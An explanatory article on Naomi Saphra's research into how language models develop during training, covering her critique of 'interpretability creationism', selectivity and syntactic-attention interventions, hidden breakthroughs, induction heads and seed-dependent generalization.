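# Naomi Saphra's research on how language models develop during training

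## What is "interpretability creationism", and what does Saphra propose instead?

Naomi Saphra is a computer scientist who studies how language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire their abilities and internal structure during training. She holds that nobody can fully explain a trained model without knowing how training produced it. She uses the term "interpretability creationism" for the habit of explaining a finished model as if it had always been the way it is. The term comes from an essay she posted on her website and then published in The Gradient in 2023 as *Interpretability Creationism*.

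According to the essay's author note, Saphra was at New York University, where she was a postdoctoral researcher after a doctorate at the University of Edinburgh. John (2026) reports in *Kempner Institute Celebrates Research Fellows Naomi Saphra and Alex Damian* that she was a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute from 2023 until 30 June 2026 and joined Boston University as an assistant professor the next day. Her choice of subject was partly forced, because she lost the ability to type as a doctoral student, as she recalls in *Naomi Saphra*, a profile by the open-model group EleutherAI. Dictating code was slow, so she picked questions that nobody else was racing to answer.

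### Training and interpretability

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in text and returns a probability for each word that might come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the data. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that followed. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, 0.5 gives about 0.69, and 1 gives 0.

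Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for bringing the loss down. The algorithm takes a small random batch of text, works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on that batch, and nudges each weight the helpful way. Then it does the same with another batch. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the basic update as

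θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where θ(t) stands for all the weights at step t, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the size of the step. Developers of large models mostly use refinements of this rule, such as Adam, but nothing in Saphra's argument turns on the difference. At any point they can save a copy of the weights, known as a checkpoint. A number called the random seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so the same code and the same text can yield different models under different seeds.

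People specify how language models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey that Saphra co-wrote. No one writes down how a model should handle grammar or French, for example. Interpretability research tries to explain how a network produces its outputs, often by examining its internals. A researcher might look for neurons (individual computing units) that respond to one kind of input, or switch off a component and see which behaviour suffers. Researchers nearly always study the finished model. In a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra said that most of her colleagues want to know how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way. Her example is a neuron that activates when the model is about to produce French. Researchers can find that neuron, and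 even show that activating it more strongly causes more French, without learning why the model came to work that way. She thinks anyone hoping to predict the model's future behaviour needs to know why.

### Just-so stories

The essay begins with a belief Europeans held for centuries, that a cuckoo honoured another bird by laying an egg in her nest, because this gave her the chance to show Christian hospitality. The host fed the cuckoo chick more eagerly than her own chicks, which it had evicted. Darwin's work on brood parasites made this belief hard to sustain, because it showed that the host is being tricked. Saphra argues that the host's devoted feeding fits both explanations, and that the history of the behaviour is needed to tell them apart. She cites the biologist Theodosius Dobzhansky's dictum that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, and in the Quanta interview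 she replaced "evolution" with "SGD".

Saphra argues that much interpretability research finds a readable pattern in a finished model, such as a neuron that responds to a single topic, and concludes that the model depends on it. She likens such conclusions to "How the Leopard Got His Spots", a tale that gives a trait a purpose without explaining how the trait arose. The conclusion may be correct, but people notice patterns that they find easy to read, and this isn't evidence that the model uses them.

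Biologists have other ways to read a trait, and the essay takes over four. A structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone: it formed early, lost its original function and stayed. It may be a prerequisite for something later, as light sensing had to come before a complex eye. Two properties may compete, as when an animal with a keen nose relies less on its eyes and loses visual acuity. Or the structure may be a side effect of training with no function at any stage, which is how Saphra uses the example of junk DNA. (The version on her website, *Interpretability Creationism*, has only three of these; competition is a later addition.)

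Each reading implies a different result from interfering with the structure. If it is vestigial, blocking it late in training should do little harm, though blocking it early might do a lot. If it is a prerequisite for a later structure, blocking it should keep the later one from appearing. If two structures compete, suppressing one should strengthen the other. If the structure is purely a side effect, removing it should be safe at any time. A finished model shows only the last stage of each of these processes.

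It is reasonable to expect leftovers because early training differs so much from late training. Early in training, language models behave much like n-gram models, which predict from the last few words alone, and they show richer linguistic patterns only later. Saphra also appeals to the Information Bottleneck Hypothesis, a contested theory that a network first memorises its inputs and later compresses them, keeping only what it needs for the output. On this theory, some early memorisation is a necessary step even though it ends up useless.

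### Why editing the finished model does not settle it

Saphra thinks that switching off a neuron to test whether it matters is better than observation alone, but still not enough. An edit usually makes a small change to a few units and can miss the way features interact. It also exposes the rest of the network to a combination of internal signals that never occurred in training. Networks can behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs, so a failure after an edit may be caused by the unfamiliar signals and reveal little about what the edited part does. In the Quanta interview, she describes a researcher who changes a neuron and sees the model become bad at French, which could happen simply because the neuron interacts strongly with everything else.

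Removing a neuron can also make a property wrongly look unimportant. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that several neurons may carry the same property, so that removing any one of them does almost nothing. They add that editing a network after training cannot show whether it needed to learn the property, because the network developed with the neuron in place.

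How much weight Saphra's objection deserves depends on the edit. Setting a neuron to zero is cruder than replacing its activation with one the same model produced on another sentence, though even the replacement may create a combination of activations that is new to the network. Researchers can still use edits, but the objection is a reason not to treat a single edit as proof.

Her worked example concerns grammar. Linguists draw a sentence as a tree in which each word attaches to the words it depends on. Some researchers have found that words close together on this tree also have similar internal representations in a language model, and have inferred that the model processes sentences hierarchically, building phrases out of smaller phrases. In "My uncle drove me to a football match", "football" and "match" are neighbours on the tree, while "uncle" and "football" are several links apart. But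 "football" and "match" also appear together very often in ordinary text, so a model that tracked only which words appear together would also give them similar representations.

The final model is consistent with both explanations, so Saphra uses the order of learning to choose between them. Early in training, models encode mostly local information, and they learn long-distance relations more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases, as a hierarchical learner would. She claims only that this makes her more confident that some models are hierarchical. She is right to be cautious, because the order of learning does not prove what produces the closeness in the end. A researcher could also study the problem without checkpoints, by comparing word pairs that co-occur equally often but sit at different distances on the syntax tree.

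### Class-selective neurons

The best-documented case for Saphra's view comes from other researchers' work on image recognition. Networks that sort photographs into classes tend to develop neurons that respond strongly to one class, such as cats, and weakly to the rest. This pattern does not by itself show that the network uses its cat neurons to recognise cats.

Leavitt and Morcos, then at Facebook AI Research, tested this by changing training itself. They scored each neuron with a selectivity index:

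SI = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest + ε)

Here μmax is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, μrest is its average for all the other classes, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. The score is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. They then added the network's average score, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the loss, so that SGD would reduce selectivity, or increase it if the sign was flipped, while the network learned the task. They trained 20 networks from different seeds for each setting.

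A penalty of strength 1 cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 in ResNet18, a standard image network, trained on a reduced image collection called Tiny ImageNet. Test accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. When selectivity was reduced to 0.12, accuracy was still no different from that of an unpenalized network, and it fell only when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to around 25% at strength 5. The researchers also checked whether the networks had spread the same selectivity across combinations of neurons, which the penalty did not target, and found that it had fallen there too.

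Saphra told Quanta that preventing these neurons from developing improves performance. The neurons were largely unnecessary in all three networks in the study, but they were harmful only in ResNet18. In ResNet20, which was trained on a smaller dataset, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect, and reducing it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by 2%. In VGG16, a fivefold reduction lowered accuracy by about half a percent.

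To investigate why networks develop such neurons, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked the index through training in ResNet-50, a larger network, on the full ImageNet collection. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). Over the next few epochs it fell to a lower, stable level in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last block of layers. Switching off the most selective neurons in the early and middle layers did more damage in the first epochs than later, though this was less clear in one of the three blocks they examined.

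They then applied the same kind of penalty at different times, leaving out the last block. A penalty of strength 20 from the start of training made accuracy clearly worse throughout, but starting the same penalty at any epoch from 1 to 5 made almost no difference. The sensitive period was therefore the first epoch. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that a network is close to linear early in training, so its late layers can reuse crude class signals from the early layers as a shortcut. They call the selectivity that remains in the early and middle layers a vestige.

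The two studies fit together better than they first appear to. In ResNet-50, too, a mild penalty of strength 1 from the start did no harm, and the damage began at about strength 5. But Ranadive and colleagues go too far in calling early selectivity "necessary", because the network caught up by epoch 20 when they lifted the penalty after four epochs. Even in the first epochs, switching off random neurons in these layers did more harm than switching off the selective ones. Forcing selectivity up early also did damage, so it may be that the first epoch is fragile and any strong intervention then does harm. In the last block, the selective neurons mattered throughout, so they are not vestigial. The studies still provide good evidence that, in image classifiers, a conspicuous feature of a finished network can matter less at the end of training than it did at the beginning. Neither study tested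 language models.

### Checkpoints, and what they cannot show

Saphra proposes that researchers repeat any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints, to see whether the behaviour changes and whether their explanation of the model's strategy still makes sense early in training. She followed this advice herself when her co-authors found that text classifiers fell into distinct clusters, by checking that one cluster was not just an earlier stage of the other. The essay names three sets of language models with public checkpoints: MultiBERTs, Pythia and Mistral (a Stanford project, unrelated to the French company).

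Comparing checkpoints can also help test whether a structure is responsible for an ability, since the two should arise together. Saphra told Quanta that she had seen something like this with a structure that appeared just before a model improved at grammar. But timing shows only a correlation, and Saphra argues in the essay that causal claims need interventions, just as researchers studying antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics rather than rely on natural exposure. The selectivity studies are persuasive because they intervened *during* training, which takes far more computation than analyzing saved checkpoints.

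Some claims can be established by studying only the finished model, such as that a certain neuron activates for a certain property or that some information is present in the model. Saphra compares these to claims about organs whose purpose was obvious even to ancient people, such as that eyes see, hearts pump blood, "and brains are refrigerators". The last example refers to the ancient belief that the brain cools the blood, which also seemed obvious but was wrong. She also admits that she has published studies of static models.

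The essay's claim of "very little overhead" is fair for open models, but not for the commercial models that most people use. Companies rarely give outsiders intermediate checkpoints, Saphra told Quanta, and access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer still.

### How far the likeness to evolution goes

SGD and biological evolution both change an existing system in small steps, with no designer to remove what earlier steps left behind. Saphra's argument depends on this similarity, though she writes that SGD is "not literally biological evolution". Vestiges can persist under SGD because when a structure stops affecting the loss, the gradient for its weights is close to zero, so SGD barely changes them. They stay unless something else reduces them, such as the common practice of weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step.

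In other respects, training is unlike evolution. Natural selection acts on populations, and the lecture notes *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) trace it to interaction between individuals, above all competition for resources. An ordinary training run has only one model, which neither reproduces nor competes. Natural selection also has no loss function, as the position paper *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) stresses, and mutations do not arise because they would help. SGD has an explicit loss function and uses it to compute which way to move. Training may be closer to learning within one lifetime, which the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) separates from the slower learning of a species through mutation and selection.

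These differences weaken the analogy as a description of SGD, but they barely affect the advice and even make it easier to follow. Biologists have an incomplete fossil record and only one history of life, whereas deep learning researchers, as Simon and colleagues point out, can record every weight and loss value and repeat the experiment. Simon and colleagues echo Saphra's use of Dobzhansky but look to physics for their own theory, which they call "learning mechanics". In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, treat a model as a snapshot of a process that changes over time, without borrowing from another science.

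### What "mechanistic" means

Explaining a model through its history doesn't help if the explanation's terms are vague. "Interpretability research should be interpretable", Saphra told Quanta. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), she and Wiegreffe had already found that researchers use the fashionable term "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways. The narrow technical meaning is work that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, the steps by which internal representations turn an input into an output. For example, researchers have explained how a model continues "ABABA" with "B": some components locate an earlier "A", and others identify what came after it. The broad technical meaning covers any study of a model's internals, causal or not. The narrow cultural meaning is whatever a particular community produces, and the broad cultural meaning is all interpretability research.

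Saphra and Wiegreffe give a historical explanation for the drift. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been analysing the insides of language models since about 2016 and had their own workshop by 2018. In 2020 Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work on image models from methods that highlight the pixels behind a decision. The contrast was real in computer vision, but when the movement turned to language models, NLP researchers were already pursuing much the same goals with similar methods.

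Many of the newcomers came from outside the field because they worried that AI threatens human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, and some opposed formal publication for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. NLP researchers publicly complained that the newcomers were reinventing their tools. The labels stopped matching the methods. For example, one popular guide counted a technique called activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper it credited with the technique. Many NLP researchers later began calling their own work mechanistic because students and funders were looking for that word.

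Saphra and Wiegreffe write from one side of the divide, since their account includes Saphra's own earlier papers among the NLP work, but they credit the newcomers with the field's popularity and urge the two groups to connect. Some later papers define the word more strictly again. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), for example, cites Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper and then gives a definition that starts from causes. Barez and colleagues (2026) describe scattered communities that have increasingly converged under the label, and count studies from the 1980s as part of its history. Simon and colleagues report a new split among mechanistic researchers, between those who want a full explanatory theory and those who want targeted fixes for particular problems.

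## What changes inside a language model when its loss suddenly drops?

The structure Saphra described to Quanta, which appeared just before a model improved at grammar, is a pattern of attention in BERT, a Google language model. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, with Saphra as last author, trained BERT from scratch and recorded when the pattern formed. They then repeated the training while blocking or encouraging the pattern, which is the kind of intervention Saphra calls for in her essay.

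### Attention that follows grammar

BERT is a masked language model. It receives a passage with some of the words hidden, here 15%, and predicts those words using the words on both sides, instead of predicting the next word. Only the hidden words count towards the loss.

Like most current language models, BERT is a Transformer, a network whose layers contain attention heads. For each word, a head assigns weights to the words of the passage, and these weights set how much information the word takes from each. In a trained BERT, some heads give most of the weight to grammatically related words. In a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may link "nests" to "ugly" and another may link it to "builds". Chen and colleagues call this tendency syntactic attention structure (SAS).

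To measure SAS, the researchers compare attention with a parse, a diagram that links each word to the "parent" word it depends on. A head's predicted parent for a word is the other word that shares the strongest attention with it, in either direction. For each type of grammatical relation, they keep the head that predicts parents most accurately. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of parents these heads get right across all relations.

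UAS measures the model's internal structure. To test what the model can do, Saphra and her coauthors used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical detail, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is correct when it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence. Guessing would score 0.5.

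### Where a curve breaks

Chen and colleagues use "breakthrough", "phase transition" and "break" interchangeably for a sudden change within a brief window of training. To put a date on one, they look for the step where the slope of a curve changes most:

break(f, Δ) = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here f is the score, t is the training step and Δ is a fixed number of steps before and after t. In an invented example with Δ set to 5,000, a grammar score is 0.52 at step 15,000, 0.53 at 20,000, 0.55 at 25,000, 0.67 at 30,000 and 0.71 at 35,000. The score rises by 0.01 in the 5,000 steps before step 20,000 and by 0.02 in the 5,000 steps after it, a difference of 0.01. It rises by 0.02 before step 25,000 and by 0.12 after it, a difference of 0.10. At step 30,000 the difference is −0.08. The break is at step 25,000, where the difference is largest and the steep climb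 begins.

When the loss is falling, the formula finds the end of the drop unless the sign is flipped. It also gives an answer for every curve, even one that barely bends, so it can show when a breakthrough happened but not whether there was one.

### The order of events in BERT

In all three of the group's runs, which differed only in random seed, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. UAS, which measures the internal structure, rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy, which measures grammatical ability, began to rise in the second part of the drop.

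The researchers checked whether the jumps came from their choice of measurement. The jumps remained when they replaced accuracy with continuous scores, such as the amount of attention on the correct word. They also remained when the researchers plotted progress against how far the weights had moved, which rules out a spell of unusually large training steps as the cause. Five public BERT runs by another team are consistent with this account, though their checkpoints are too far apart to show which change came first.

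The group also estimated the complexity of BERT's internal representations, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe them, but the result is harder to interpret. Complexity fell for most of training but rose between the jump in SAS and the jump in grammatical ability. Chen and colleagues read the rise as a burst of memorisation, in line with the contested Information Bottleneck theory, which Saphra's essay also draws on.

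### Blocking and promoting the structure

To find out whether the grammar depends on SAS, they added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

For each linked pair, the added term uses the strongest attention in each direction from any head in any layer. When λ is positive, this attention increases the loss, so training suppresses SAS; a negative λ has the opposite effect. The term requires parses of the training text, which the researchers got by running an automatic parser over Wikipedia.

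The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, which the models attempted after some extra training on each.

| Training | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| SAS promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| SAS suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| SAS suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

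Suppressing syntactic attention structure (SAS) throughout training made the model worse on every measure, including grammar. But promoting SAS raised the loss even more, and the lowest loss came from a model in which SAS was suppressed only briefly at the start of training.

Chen and colleagues explain this by simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions before complicated ones. A simple strategy learned early can crowd out a better one. They think SAS competes in this way with some other strategy, because the suppressed model's loss first dropped sharply at about 6,000 steps, long before the main drop in normal training, and for a while this model did better than the normally trained one. The other strategy seems to use more distant words and depend less on their position. The evidence for that is indirect. The suppressed model first improved at filling gaps when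 it had a long stretch of context, and its attention was less concentrated on nearby words.

The results depended heavily on when the researchers removed the penalty. Suppressing SAS briefly made it arrive sooner and with a larger jump, but after a long suppression the jump never came. The models that did worst on every measure were those that had the penalty removed around step 6,000, in the middle of the other transition. Changing a training run's settings partway through may therefore be risky, although the evidence comes from one model and one kind of penalty.

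### Is SAS necessary for grammar?

The paper's abstract overstates the results when it says that SAS "is necessary for the development of grammatical capabilities". The suppressed model scored 0.67 on BLiMP, where guessing scores 0.5 and a normal model scores 0.74. Suppression therefore removed somewhat less than a third of the normal model's advantage over guessing.

Grammar doesn't just follow a model's general quality. The model with SAS promoted had by far the highest loss and the lowest GLUE score, yet its grammar was as good as normal. So the suppressed model's higher loss isn't enough to explain its worse grammar.

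A different objection comes from comparing finished models. Across 25 public BERT runs with different seeds, UAS predicted neither the loss nor the BLiMP score. Chen and colleagues report this themselves, as a reason to test the importance of SAS by intervening during training rather than take it for granted. The result is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because all 25 models had developed SAS, with UAS between roughly 0.38 and 0.46, and their BLiMP scores were nearly identical, so there was little variation to correlate.

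A more serious problem is that the penalty must also restrict attention to neighbouring words in general, because grammatically linked words are often next to each other. The researchers concede that the true cause may be something closely associated with SAS. They reply that their penalty targets syntax as narrowly as they could manage, and that grammatical ability still came after SAS when they shifted when SAS appeared.

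They also soften "necessary" in their discussion, writing that certain capabilities depend on SAS but the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of them. The averages don't show much of a recovery. At 300,000 steps the suppressed model scored 0.62 on BLiMP and the normal one 0.75, each with a standard error of 0.05. By then the briefly suppressed model had lost its advantage and had the same loss as the normal one, 1.55, so brief suppression saved some training time but didn't produce a better model.

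The safest reading is that SAS, or something close to it, contributes substantially to BERT's grammar and has to form before much of that grammar appears. No one could have learned this much from the finished model alone.

### Breakthroughs that the loss curve hides

Most training runs have smooth loss curves, without a visible drop like BERT's. Sudden changes may still occur inside the model when the curve is smooth. The suppressed BERT's loss, for example, declined gradually after 6,000 steps, but its use of context improved in a series of jumps, first with long contexts and then with shorter ones.

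*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks systematically for sudden jumps in learning. If a model learns many skills abruptly but at different times, the sum of their learning curves can still be smooth. An earlier workshop version, *Loss in the Crowd* (2024), tested this idea only on arithmetic.

Splitting the loss by example is the obvious first step, but it isn't enough, because predicting a single word or digit may draw on several skills. So the researchers also split each example's loss by direction. A direction here is a recipe for changing all the weights at once in fixed proportions. Between two checkpoints the weights move some distance along each direction, and the method, called POLCA, credits part of the change in loss to each of these movements:

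change credited to direction b ≈ (slope of the example's loss along b) × (distance moved along b)

The formula also includes a small correction for curvature. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the weights move 0.1 along b. For the tens digit of 387 + 456, which needs a carried 1, the slope is −2, so the formula attributes a loss change of −0.2 to b. For 321 + 456, which needs no carrying, the slope is 0, so the formula attributes no change to b. If movement in other directions raises the loss on the first sum by 0.15, its ordinary loss falls by only 0.05, and most of the improvement along b doesn't show up in it.

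Kangaslahti and colleagues choose directions in which the loss surface is most sharply curved, adding a new one at regular intervals, and discard those along which the average loss rises. For each remaining direction, they add up each example's credits over training to get a curve. They then use a clustering algorithm to group examples with similar curves, without having to specify beforehand which skills to look for.

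They first tried this on a small Transformer with about nine million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated digits by position (ones, tens and so on) but not by whether they involved a carry. Digits with a carry made up 51% of the best cluster, compared with 97% using POLCA and 79% using an older method that credits individual weights instead of directions.

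The groups found with POLCA improve abruptly only in the loss credited to one direction, while their ordinary loss changes smoothly. So "hidden breakthrough" is a narrower claim than it may sound, since someone testing the model on sums with carrying might not see a jump.

The researchers count a cluster as having a hidden breakthrough if its average break, calculated with the same formula as in the BERT study, comes after step 1,000, when the overall loss has flattened. By this measure, 35.5% of the POLCA clusters had hidden breakthroughs, and none of the clusters based on ordinary loss did. But the researchers set no minimum size for the jump, so the count shows when these curves bend most but little about how sharply they bend.

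As a control, the researchers split the loss along random directions. Their best cluster still contained 90% carries, though it missed more of the carries overall, and only 3% of the clusters had hidden breakthroughs. Splitting the loss by direction therefore accounts for much of the success in finding the skill, but finding late breakthroughs depends on choosing good directions.

They then trained a model of 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. Of 26 usable directions, 22 had at least one cluster that a simple grammatical label could describe. One cluster consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the model improved on one cluster, noun phrases that rename the noun before them, while getting worse on another, similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. These results are suggestive, but Wikipedia, unlike addition, has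 no answer key, and the researchers refined the labels by hand.

Kangaslahti and colleagues infer that a model either knows a concept or does not, "with little middle ground". Two small models are weak evidence for that claim. Examining larger models would take a lot of resources because the method needs very frequent checkpoints. It is also still unclear which directions are best to use.

### Induction heads

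In the best-known case of abrupt learning, a language model acquires a circuit that continues "ABABA" with "B". The circuit takes two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about each word to the word after it. The second, called the induction head, uses this information to find the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, and makes that word more likely to come next.

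In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic followed 34 Transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to predict better as a text goes on, by comparing the loss on the 500th token (a word or piece of a word) with the loss on the 50th. The gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training and then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve showed a bump. BERT's drop falls within that range, at 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens (based on 256 passages of 512 tokens per step), but the models are so different that this may be a coincidence.

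The new ability also made some predictions worse. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursley" on its later appearances, but worse at completing the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always preceded "Dursley" until then.

One-layer models cannot build the two-step circuit, and they developed hardly any in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, in-context learning did develop in one-layer models, and it appeared earlier in deeper ones. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational and sometimes comes from only 15 checkpoints. The researchers also suggest a rival explanation, that models learn to combine heads across layers at this point and that induction heads are just one of several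 results.

### Progress before the drop

Later work found that a model can also change internally before its loss suddenly drops. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer Transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list, with the sums wrapping round at 17. The model learned early to get the first output right, which only required copying the first number. Before the loss fell abruptly, the model tended to repeat one answer at the other positions, and its internal representations of those positions became almost identical.

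The model was already putting a growing share of its attention on the correct numbers during the plateau, before the loss moved much. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on those numbers by 10 from the start, the model learned faster, and when they scaled it down, the plateau lasted longer. Supplying the attention weights from the end of training removed the plateau, while supplying other parts from the end of training did not help. Gopalani and Hu found the same repetition and near-identical representations early in the training of two families of real language models, Pythia and OLMo-2, but did not test whether attention is the bottleneck there. Why attention is so slow to learn remains unexplained.

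The attention structure developed suddenly in BERT, but in this model it developed gradually before the loss suddenly dropped. The two findings are compatible because the tasks and models differ, and together they show that behaviour can change abruptly without an abrupt internal cause.

### Phase transitions as geometry

Developmental interpretability is a research programme that tries to understand networks through the stages in which their structure forms. Its adherents define those stages by the shape of the loss surface around the current weights. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, track a quantity called the local learning coefficient, λ (unrelated to the λ in the BERT study). It describes how fast the volume V of nearby weight settings with almost equally low loss shrinks as the tolerance ε goes to zero.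 Leaving out a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

For a single weight w, a loss valley shaped like w² has λ = 1/2, and a flatter one shaped like w⁴ has λ = 1/4. If the loss may rise by at most 0.0001, the first valley is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide. A low λ means many changes to the weights make no difference to the loss, which one can read as a sign of a simpler model.

The researchers draw a boundary wherever the curve of λ over training briefly flattens. In a two-layer language model with about three million weights, this gave five stages. The model first learned which word tends to follow which, then common short phrases. The two halves of the induction circuit formed in the third and fourth stages. Even in this textbook phase change, the heads involved had begun to connect during the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's output or attention patterns. The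 researchers found nothing notable in the fifth stage.

All these studies speak of transitions or abrupt learning, but they do not mean the same thing:

| Study | What it follows | What marks the change |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Attention structure, grammar or loss | The step where the slope changes most |
| Kangaslahti and colleagues | Loss credited to one direction | The same, once the overall loss is flat |
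| Olsson and colleagues | In-context learning | A window of rapid improvement |
| Gopalani and Hu | Loss on an algorithmic task | A long plateau, then a sharp fall |
| Hoogland and colleagues | Geometry of the loss surface | Flat points on either side of a stage |

The choice of definition affects what counts as sudden. A break is a single step at which a curve bends, while a stage lies between two pauses and can be long and gradual. In the small language model, the stage in which induction heads formed ran from step 8,500 to step 17,000. The definitions also differ in what a researcher must know in advance. Chen and colleagues had to suspect that grammar mattered before they could measure it. With POLCA and λ, researchers can detect a change without first suspecting what it will be, but they still have to work out what changed.

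Chen and colleagues saw complexity rise between BERT's two jumps, which Hoogland and colleagues cite as a possible link between the approaches. But λ fell during the third stage, while part of the induction circuit was forming, and Hoogland and colleagues have no full theory of why a model should become simpler at that point. They also have not yet shown that changes in the geometry cause changes in the model.

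## Why do training runs that differ only in random seed give different models?

In the BERT study, all three training runs went through the same changes in the same order despite having different random seeds. But changing the seed can also produce models that treat unfamiliar inputs in opposite ways, even when they score almost the same on ordinary test data. This can happen when more than one strategy fits the training data and small random differences decide which one a model learns. Saphra and her co-authors first found such a split in text classifiers, and later argued that the same kind of chance explains why some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models.

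### Separate basins on the loss surface

Fine-tuning adapts a general language model to one task by training it a little further. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, with Saphra as last author, compared 100 copies of BERT that another team had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples. The seed determined only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small layer that outputs the answer.

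"The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that relies only on shared words will label both as implied. Ordinary test data rarely expose this shortcut, so researchers use test sets with many sentence pairs on which it fails.

To compare two models, the group treated each one's weights as a point in space and moved along the straight line between the points:

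θ(α) = αθA + (1 − α)θB

At α = 1 this gives model A, at α = 0 model B, and at α = 0.5 a model whose every weight is the average of the two. The researchers measured the loss on ordinary test sentences at steps of 0.1 in α. If the loss stays low along the whole line between two models, they lie in the same basin, a connected low region of the loss surface. If two models each have a loss of 0.4 and their average has a loss of 0.7, a barrier 0.3 high separates them. The researchers defined the distance between two models as the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them, then used a clustering algorithm to group the models by distance.

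The models fell into two clusters. The smaller one, with 12 models, averaged 83.9% on ordinary test data and the larger one 84.4%. On traps like the dog and the cat, the smaller cluster got 9.6% right and the larger one 30.1%. The smaller cluster treated sentences more or less as unordered bags of words, while the larger one was sensitive to sentence structure. Juneja and colleagues call the models in the larger cluster "generalizing", although they did worse on the traps than guessing, which would have scored 50%.

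The group tested whether the weaker models simply needed more training, using checkpoints from a second task, spotting duplicate questions, where 100 more models had also split into two clusters. As training went on, weak models near the boundary drifted towards the better cluster, but those deep inside the weaker cluster moved closer to its centre. This suggests that the weaker cluster is not just an earlier stage of training. Fine-tuning lasted only three passes through the data, though, so the test cannot rule out that these models would leave the cluster much later.

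Models don't always split this way. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one model out of 48 lay outside the main cluster, and it generalized better than the rest. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters. The researchers also easily found curved paths between the basins on which the loss hardly changed, so the basins are separate only along straight lines.

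### Two rules for forming a question

Classifiers trained on real text can learn many shortcuts at once, which makes it hard to tell why a run ends up with one solution rather than another. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) used a much simpler task with two known solutions, in which a small Transformer turns statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The model could learn a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Every question in the training data fits both rules.

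The two rules give different results on the test sentences. The linear rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule produces the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on this out-of-distribution test, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%.

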